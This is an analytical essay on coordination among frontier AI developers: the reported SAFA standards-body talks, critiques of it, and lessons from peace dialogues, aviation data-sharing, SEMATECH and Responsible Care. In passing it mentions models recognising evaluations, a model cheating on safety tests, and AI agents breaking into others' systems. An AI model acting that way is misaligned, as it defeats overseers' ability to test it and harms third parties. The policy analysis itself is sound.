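In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new American organisation to check the strongest models before release. He wanted industry to fund most of it so that it could attract skilled staff and afford enough computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then began talks, though the exact date is unclear. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed people who said the talks had started before Amodei's essay of 12 September. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea.

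Hassabis's proposal and OpenAI's confirmation are on the record. Nearly all the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for a second article, published on 24 September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeats the main points and notes that her own publication had not verified them. A longer summary is in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. These articles should therefore count as one source:

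- Name. The companies had tentatively chosen the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.
- Functions. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, support outside testers and decide what qualifications auditors need. It would also define what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. Its powers to enforce any of this are unclear.
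- Testing. The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to, because they thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.
- Leadership. The group had considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. None of them had reportedly accepted.
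- Membership. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the founders. The reports don't explain who else could join or how members would vote.

Independent scientific advisers may be hard to find. Beth Barnes, one possible adviser, runs METR, which evaluates the founders' models and might need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano, another, advises the government centre and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Either could give good advice, but each would need to stay out of some decisions.

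The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The White House had reportedly told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The detailed reports date from late September, and it remains unconfirmed whether SAFA had launched, appointed leaders or gained members by early December.

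### Could the leaders write rules for themselves?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to leaving open "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere had joined OpenAI and Anthropic at the Geneva talks in 2023, so it probably does not object to rivals meeting. It also has a commercial reason to oppose rules that its larger competitors write.

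The objection holds even if the founders mean well. Suppose SAFA required an audit that costs $5 million per model. One audit would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. The test could also favour the founders. In the cross-evaluation, a format built for Claude caused problems for OpenAI's models, even though Anthropic tried to be fair and reported the problem itself. A Cohere model might have the same difficulty with a SAFA test built around the founders' models, and Cohere might have no vote on whether to change it.

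Meta's position is less clear. Mark Zuckerberg thought developers already had enough reason to move at a safe pace, which suggests he might see little need for a new body, but he was not discussing SAFA. Meta has accepted looser forms of cooperation. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and one of its researchers signed the joint paper.

The press accounts don't include a direct reply to Gomez from the founders. Hassabis's argument about funding is a reason for industry to pay for testing, but not for three companies to write the rules. Independent auditors and a chief executive from outside the companies would give outsiders some influence. The leading developers also know a lot about how frontier models fail, so a body that excluded them might produce worse tests.

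The founders modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA, as reported, would have no such supervisor. The comparison therefore partly supports Gomez's objection, which is a strong one against the September plan. The objection would be weaker if smaller developers could vote, if SAFA tried its tests on their models before adopting the tests, and if fees depended on company size.

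### What a neutral party might have added

| Case | What the companies disclosed | Who could check it | Neutral party | Did the work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation, 2025 | Released models with some filters relaxed, and results from internal tests | The other company before publication; outsiders only in part, because they lacked the relaxed filters and some of the tests | Apollo helped, but its role is unclear | Each company continued its own testing, with no second joint round apparent |
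| Joint paper, 2025 | Arguments based on published research | Any reader | Researchers at Apollo and a UK government institute wrote it with company advisers | Yes, mostly inside each company |
| Talks on SAFA, 2026 | A general plan; what they told each other is unknown | Nobody outside the talks, apart from OpenAI's confirmation that they were taking place | None reported | Yes, until at least late September |

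OpenAI and Anthropic handled much of the cross-evaluation well by themselves. They agreed on its scope, gave each other special access and published unflattering findings about each other's products. A facilitator seems unnecessary when two willing companies test released models. Felstead expected developers to exchange technical information in more depth by working together directly than through an industry body, and the cross-evaluation somewhat supports this.

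Personal ties probably helped. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI helped arrange the cross-evaluation and signed the joint paper, which Hobbhahn also signed. Ethan Perez of Anthropic co-wrote both Anthropic's report and the joint paper. Researchers who know each other may not need a convener to introduce them, but a company without such ties might never be invited.

These cases also give too favourable a picture of what developers can do on their own, because failed attempts are much less likely to become public. If two companies discussed a cross-evaluation and their lawyers stopped it, outsiders might never hear about it.

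The cross-evaluation most lacked an independent evaluator. One could have run both companies' tests on all six models, in a set-up both had approved, and used a grader from neither company. OpenAI suggests that bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can add particular value by standardising this kind of work. The evaluator would need good engineers much more than experience in running difficult conversations.

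A facilitator could have helped more after the first round of tests. Anthropic had seen that its format handicapped OpenAI's models, and both companies had seen models suspect they were being tested, so they had good questions for a second round. They could have agreed on a shared format and equal access to the models' reasoning, then named someone at each company to carry out the work. They may have discussed this privately, but neither report contains such a plan. Developers A, B and C could also start by testing each other's released models, then bring in a facilitator to help them agree on the next experiment.

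An exchange of that kind would still leave out the models that most worry A, B and C. Anthropic had no access to GPT-5, which OpenAI launched only weeks after Anthropic finished its tests. A, B and C suspect that their newest models recognise tests. If those models are unreleased, the developers would need either a trusted intermediary or much more trust in each other than the cross-evaluation required.

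A convener would have been most useful at the start of the SAFA talks. It could have invited Cohere, Meta and some smaller developers before the founders settled on a name and started looking for a chief executive. A facilitator could then have asked the founders to restate Gomez's concern until he accepted their wording. He might still have opposed SAFA, but the founders would have learned, while they could still change the plan, whether he mainly wanted a vote, lower costs or government supervision.

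## What facilitated dialogue has achieved in other fields

The three cases that AI developers organised themselves can't show how much a facilitator adds, because none had a neutral person running the discussion. Other fields have longer records, and this section draws on three political conflicts and three industries. The industrial cases are easier to measure than the political ones, but they involve permanent organisations that do much more than hold meetings.

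### Whether a workshop changes the people who attend

*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) studied a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka, where civil war had divided the Sinhalese majority from the Tamil minority. It compared participants with two groups who had not taken part. A year later, participants showed more empathy for the other ethnic group than either comparison group did. They also gave more money to help poor children of the other ethnicity.

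The donations make the result more convincing because they cost participants money. Someone who has spent four days at a peace workshop knows which answers the researchers would like and can easily give them. The one-year gap also helps, since many people feel warmly towards each other on the last day of a good workshop and that feeling may fade.

The main concern is that people who agree to spend four days with members of a rival group may already be more sympathetic than those who don't. Suppose willing people score 6 on an empathy scale, unwilling people score 4, and the workshop changes nobody. If everyone at the workshop was willing but only half of a comparison group was, the workshop group would average 6 and the comparison group 5. The workshop would seem to have raised empathy by a point, and the gap would still be there a year later. A second comparison group removes this problem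 only if its members were as willing to attend as the participants.

Random assignment deals with selection better, and a more recent experiment used it for youth camps that mixed Hindus and Muslims in India. Six weeks after the camps, young people in the control group gave 6% less to strangers of the other religion than to strangers of their own, while campers gave roughly the same to both, according to VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research. A year later, the campers still had twice as many friends from the other religion as the control group. But camps that added contact between the groups had worse results among Hindus, so a convener shouldn't assume that more time together is always better.

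Other programmes have had less success. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact*, an evaluation of the NCS, a large British scheme for adolescents, found no evidence that the scheme directly improved relations between groups. An earlier study of the scheme had found a small improvement four to six months afterwards. The later evaluation suggests that the effect may be indirect and take time to appear. It also notes that small or statistically insignificant effects are common in this kind of research.

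Contact seems to work best when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate on it and have the support of people in authority. *Dialogue intervention for youth amidst intractable conflict attenuates neural prejudice response* cites a review of over 500 studies for this, and notes that these conditions are rare in long violent conflicts. Researchers from developers A, B and C could meet all four if their managers approved of the session, so the political studies may understate how well the researchers would get on. However, they probably get on fairly well already, and a researcher from A who makes friends at B still needs permission to run the test.

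### From an unofficial dialogue to official talks in Tajikistan

The Inter-Tajik Dialogue is the best-documented case of an unofficial group whose members and ideas reached official talks. It began in March 1993, less than a year into Tajikistan's civil war, and was the first use of Saunders's sustained dialogue. The organisers contacted more than a hundred Tajikistanis to find people willing to talk and able to listen, according to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation. They chose people from the second or third level of authority, who could explore ideas more freely than leaders could.

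*Tajikistan's Peace Process* (Mullojanov, 2023) describes how the group turned its discussions into text. Participants met for about three days, three times a year, and set their own agenda. A few of them, known as the editing group, drafted a memorandum by the end of the second day, and everyone revised and approved it on the third. Officials on each side briefed their participants before a meeting and received a report afterwards.

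The path to official talks was fairly short:

- In October 1993, the fourth meeting discussed how to start negotiations. The obstacle was that the opposition was scattered and divided, so nobody knew who could represent it.
- Within two months, opposition leaders met in Tehran and agreed on a common platform. Two members of the Dialogue signed it, and several joined the new opposition body's steering group.
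- In January 1994, opposition members brought the platform to the fifth meeting. Pro-government members questioned them about it for two days and promised to report to the government.
- A month later, the government accepted an invitation to talks under a United Nations mediator.
- In March, the Dialogue wrote its first joint memorandum, on how to organise the negotiations.
- In April, the official talks opened. One member of the government's delegation and two members of the opposition's also belonged to the Dialogue.

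Some of the Dialogue's ideas then appeared in the peace agreement of June 1997, but others did not. The first memorandum had recommended four working groups, and the commission that carried out the agreement had four sub-commissions. Four Dialogue participants served on the commission. Slim (2005), in *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan*, adds that the Dialogue began discussing a "transitional period" in March 1995, and that the agreement adopted the concept. But the Dialogue's proposed forum for the country's regions and political groups was never created, although the president and the opposition leader had both endorsed it in 1996. The official negotiators also didn't adopt the Dialogue's proposal to include every faction.

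An idea that appears first in a memorandum and later in an agreement may have reached the negotiators by another route. Military, political, legal and refugee questions are a fairly obvious way to divide a peace process, and the negotiators might have chosen four groups without any advice. Influence is more likely because some delegates took part in both sets of talks. Slim reports that people who attended both believe the Dialogue discussed the ideas first. The UN's envoy also thought the Dialogue had "clearly facilitated compromise at the negotiation table". These are informed opinions, but Slim helped to organise the Dialogue and Mullojanov was a member of it. Both Slim and Conciliation Resources concede that it is almost impossible to say which of the many influences on the government mattered most.

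The other influences were powerful. Mullojanov reports that Russia threatened to stop supporting the Tajik government if it refused to negotiate. After the Taliban took Kabul in September 1996, the Afghan commander who had sheltered the opposition's fighters told them to leave or lose their supplies. One person Mullojanov's team interviewed said that the opposition refused to sign shortly before the signing, then signed within hours after Russia's foreign minister threatened to bomb its camps.

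The dates help to separate these influences. Official talks began in 1994, but Mullojanov puts the breakthrough in 1996, when the war had reached a stalemate and outside pressure was growing. The Dialogue had been meeting throughout, so it can't easily explain why agreement came then. It more plausibly helped the talks begin and influenced what the agreement contained. One senior Tajik official said that after six meetings of the Dialogue, nobody could credibly argue that negotiation was impossible.

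The agreement ended the war but did not give the opposition a lasting share of power. It gave the opposition 30% of government posts, but only until elections. The government's party then won 36 seats in parliament, while the main opposition party won 2. The government gradually removed opposition officials and banned the main opposition party in 2015. Mullojanov blames the opposition's negotiators partly for not insisting on detailed procedures to enforce the agreement. A, B and C could make a similar mistake if they agreed on a test protocol without deciding who would notice when a company stopped using it.

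Mullojanov argues that unofficial dialogue needs to continue for a long time, have close links to the official process and be part of official decision-making. The Tajik group met the first two conditions but was not part of official decision-making. At A, making the dialogue part of decision-making might mean a rule that the safety team must consider the joint test results before each release. A friendly relationship between A's researchers and its head of safety would only provide a close link to the official process.

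### Kelman's workshops and the problem of transfer

The Israeli–Palestinian case is more famous, but the evidence for influence is weaker. In the Oslo accords of 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised each other and agreed on a plan for limited Palestinian self-government. Kelman (1995), in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough*, claimed that his workshops had helped by preparing people who could negotiate productively, producing information and ideas that the negotiators used, and encouraging a political atmosphere in which a new relationship seemed possible.

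Rouhana, who ran some of these workshops with Kelman, found no clear empirical evidence for the claims but does show that they were plausible. Before Oslo, Israeli law forbade Israelis to meet PLO representatives, yet one continuing workshop brought a PLO representative together with members of Israel's parliament, a former ambassador and a future minister. This and hundreds of other meetings may have made official talks easier to defend in public. But Israel's government also had strategic reasons to negotiate. The Gulf War had weakened the PLO, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the confrontation with Palestinians in the occupied territories was continuing. Rouhana thinks the meetings may have built support that the government could draw on once it wanted to talk, which is a weaker claim than saying they persuaded it to talk.

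His doubts concern transfer, the passage of ideas or changed attitudes from a workshop into the decisions of the participants' organisations. For transfer to happen, participants have to learn something, remember it when they get home, and use it. Even then, their organisation may ignore them. If each of these four steps had a 60% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed only about 13% of the time. (The figure is invented, but it shows how a workshop could satisfy most of its participants and rarely change a decision.)

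Rouhana saw the second step fail among Israelis and Palestinians who met repeatedly for years. They could not always apply what they had learned at one meeting to events that happened before the next, especially when violence had increased, and some had to learn it again. Kelman's explanation is that a new attitude towards an opponent exists alongside the old one, which can return at full strength when circumstances change. Participants may also water down what they learned until it has little effect, or keep it to themselves because colleagues could accuse them of siding with the enemy.

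A's researchers would face milder pressures, since nobody is likely to call them traitors for saying that B's method is better than their own. But during the dialogue they might understand B's reasons for withholding a score, then return to a company preparing for a launch and conclude that B was just protecting its lead. Unlike Kelman's participants, they would also have a written protocol and working code, which don't fade as attitudes do and which colleagues who never attended can run.

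The published literature probably makes transfer look more common than it is. Fisher's *Analyzing Successful Transfer Effects in Interactive Conflict Resolution* introduces a book of successful cases, including Kelman's workshops, the Tajik Dialogue and Burton's first workshop on Indonesia and Malaysia. These cases can show how transfer happens, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them because the book leaves out workshops that did not produce transfer.

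Looking for a single cause can also be misleading. Kriesberg's *Mediation and the Transformation of the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* examines what different mediators contributed at different stages, from American presidents, who had leverage, to unofficial facilitators with few resources of their own. If a facilitator prepares people to talk and a president later pushes them to sign, both may have been necessary.

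A convener working with A, B and C could measure transfer better than most political facilitators have. Each company could give the convener a sealed note before the session describing its plans for evaluation awareness over the next six months, and the convener could later compare those plans with what the company did. Better still, the companies could list six research questions of similar difficulty and choose three at random for facilitated sessions. If they made much more joint progress on those three than on the others, the sessions would be a likely reason. Six questions are too few for a precise estimate, and people who meet about one question will probably discuss the others too, but the comparison would still be stronger evidence than a survey in which participants say they were satisfied.

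### Airlines that pool their records

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is the most encouraging industrial case. American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed it in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death in commercial flying by 80% in ten years. Its members study accidents, agree on the likely causes and choose measures to prevent them. An industry representative and an FAA official co-lead it.

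In 2007 the FAA and the industry added a data-sharing programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It works roughly as follows:

1. Each airline collects data from its aircraft's flight recorders and confidential reports from its pilots and other staff.
2. The airline makes the records available, without the names of crew members, under an agreement that limits their use to safety.
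3. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, combines them with other material such as radar tracks and weather records.
4. A board of industry and government members decides which questions MITRE should study.
5. Airlines receive industry-wide results and can compare their own record with the average, but can't see a named competitor's.
6. CAST uses the findings to choose new precautions and check whether earlier ones are working.

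The FAA agreed not to use the pooled data to punish airlines or crews. A pilot who expects a penalty for reporting a mistake will be tempted not to report it.

Pooling data helps because the warning signs of an accident are rare. Suppose ten airlines each make 2,000 landings a year at the same airport, and one landing in 4,000 sets off a warning that the aircraft is too close to a hillside. Each airline would see one such warning every two years on average, and might blame the crew. The pooled data would include about five a year, enough for an analyst to suspect the approach route.

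The FAA has reported that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, which beat CAST's target. The FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so neither CAST nor ASIAS was solely responsible. There was also no group of similar airlines outside CAST to compare with its members. Some of CAST's precautions became law. For example, the FAA required airliners to carry a system that warns pilots about terrain ahead, so a meeting of experts and a legal order both contributed to the same improvement.

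ASIAS started only near the end of the period, so it can have contributed very little to the 83%. Its value is in what came later, and the 83% figure isn't good evidence for pooling data.

The end date also makes the result look better. US airlines had no passenger deaths in crashes in 2007 or 2008, but a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 killed 50 people. Fatal accidents are now so rare that one crash can change the rate for a whole year. The long-term trend is still very good, but the exact percentage depends on the end date.

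Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, and 67 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board reported two months later that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. These incidents were already on record, but the authorities had not changed the helicopter route. If A, B and C set up a shared database of test failures, they should also decide who will search it for patterns and who must respond to the findings.

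AI developers would gain more varied examples from a pool, whereas airlines mainly gain more examples. An airline can't crash aircraft to study the causes, but developer A can run a million prompts through its own model in a day, so it rarely lacks examples. The histories of B's and C's models would add the variety that A lacks, but they contain much more valuable secrets than a record of a landing does.

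### SEMATECH and what happens to research budgets

Fourteen American semiconductor companies founded SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. They shared the cost of research on chip manufacturing, and the US government contributed roughly $100 million a year, about half of the budget. SEMATECH shows how sharing research may affect competitors' own research budgets, though it was not a safety programme.

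Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested two explanations of what such a consortium does. The first is that it commits members to do more of the research that rivals can copy, since each firm otherwise has a reason to spend too little and wait for the others. Their total research spending should then rise. The second is that it lets members share results and stop repeating each other's work, which should reduce their spending. Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American semiconductor firms and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year in total, which supports the second explanation.

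The estimate depends on how closely the other firms match what the members would have done alone. Companies chose whether to join, so members might have had other reasons to spend less. If the figure is about right, it weakens the case for the government's subsidy, because members that save money by sharing already have a reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

A fall in spending on safety research could be good or bad. Suppose companies A, B and C would each spend $10 million to develop a test for evaluation awareness, but could develop one together for $12 million, saving $18 million. If they spent the savings on other safety problems, the public would get more safety research for the same money. If they moved the savings to product development, the public would have one test instead of three, and a flaw in it would affect all three companies. A convener could ask the companies to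 agree beforehand how much of any savings to keep in their safety budgets, though competition lawyers should review the wording first.

SEMATECH also learned what its members were willing to share. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes its shift from developing manufacturing processes jointly to helping the companies that supplied its members' equipment. The members didn't want to reveal their best processes to rivals, but they all gained from better machines. A, B and C might find it easier to work together on improving the tools they buy or borrow, such as test software from outside evaluators, than to compare their training methods.

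### Responsible Care and promises without penalties

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code, is a warning about what may happen when rivals promise to be safer and nobody enforces the promise. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with the code, which covered pollution, accidents, transport and contact with local communities. Every member had to sign it.

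*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using the emissions that American factories must report to the government, adjusting for each plant's size and sector. Members didn't reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

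Companies chose whether to join the association, so this comparison also has a selection problem. Members may have polluted more to begin with, or had plants that were harder to clean up. A later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to correct for this. It estimated that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants whose owners did not.

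The same researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that taking part reduced them by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every hundred plants. So Responsible Care was not a complete failure. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore have used the shared advice on preventing accidents but neglected the advice on pollution.

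Both later studies use data that end in 2001. The association has since required independent certification, so the results may not apply to the current programme.

For A, B and C, a flawed test is a little like each of these. If a model cheats on A's safety tests and then damages a customer's systems, A loses money, so it has a reason to use a better test. It has less reason if the damage falls on strangers who can't trace it to A. So a joint commitment to run the better test is most likely to hold for failures that would embarrass the company, and outside checks are most needed for failures that wouldn't.

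### Comparing the cases with AI developers

| Case | Neutral party | Government's or regulator's role | Measured outcome | Sanctions | Did participants gain from safety or peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan workshop | The organisers | None in the measured results | Empathy and donations after a year | None | Not measured |
| Inter-Tajik Dialogue | American and Russian moderators | The UN mediated the official talks; Russia and others applied pressure | Shared delegates and ideas; a peace agreement with many causes | Loss of military and financial support, threatened by outside powers | Yes, once neither side could win |
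| Israeli–Palestinian workshops | Kelman and colleagues | Leaders knew of some meetings but were not bound by them | None that anyone can separate from other causes | None | Partly, as strategic interests changed |
| CAST and ASIAS | MITRE, for the pooled data | The FAA helps to lead the work and can make rules | An 83% fall in fatality risk, with several causes | The FAA can enforce its rules, but not by using the pooled data | Yes, because crashes frighten all passengers |
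| SEMATECH | The consortium's own staff | The government paid about half | Members' research spending, down about $300 million a year | None for safety | Not a safety programme |
| Responsible Care | None; the trade association ran it | The government collected and published emissions data | No faster fall in pollution, but fewer accidents | None that were effective when King and Lenox studied it | More for accidents than for pollution |

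The two cases with the most visible results, Tajikistan and aviation, both involved a powerful outsider. Russia could cut off an army's support, and the FAA could ground an airline. Neither ran the confidential discussions alone, but everyone taking part knew what these outsiders could do. In Responsible Care, where companies had the least to fear from breaking their promises, pollution didn't fall any faster. The six cases differ in too many other ways to prove that power was the reason, but they suggest that a facilitator's lack of power is less of a weakness when someone else has it.

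When one AI company's agents break into someone else's systems, customers and politicians become suspicious of the whole industry, much as one airline's crash frightens other airlines' passengers. The whole chemical industry came under similar suspicion after Bhopal. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to help each other, but it also lets the worst performer benefit from the others' good name, so developers would need some way to check each other's work.

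The resemblance is weaker on secrecy. Airlines mostly buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers and compete on fares, routes and service. An airline that explains how its pilots avoided hitting a hillside reveals almost nothing that helps it compete. A, B and C build their own products, and a full explanation of a safety failure may reveal how they built them. In this respect they are more like SEMATECH's members, which preferred to work on their suppliers' equipment.

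Aviation also has an undisputed count of fatal crashes, because people agree on what one is and an independent body investigates each. There is no comparable measure of a model's ability to recognise tests, because the score changes with the prompts. Developers A, B and C could all report better scores while their tests became less reliable. They would need to agree on a measure before they could find out whether working together had helped.

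AI models also change faster than aircraft. CAST had ten years to reach its target and worked on aircraft that stay in service for decades, so it had time to see whether a precaution worked. AI developers replace their models so quickly that a two-year project might produce a useful method, but its findings might be about models that few people still use.

Finally, safety can give an AI developer a private advantage as well as a shared one. Airlines rarely advertise that they crash less than their rivals, partly because this would remind passengers of the danger, but AI developers do compete for business customers who want a reliable model. If A believes its better tests win contracts from banks and hospitals, sharing them would help the industry's reputation but cost A some sales. A would be more willing to share a test for a failure that drives customers away from every developer than one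 for a failure that drives them from B to A. A convener can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking each company privately whether it would rather its competitors had the problem or didn't.
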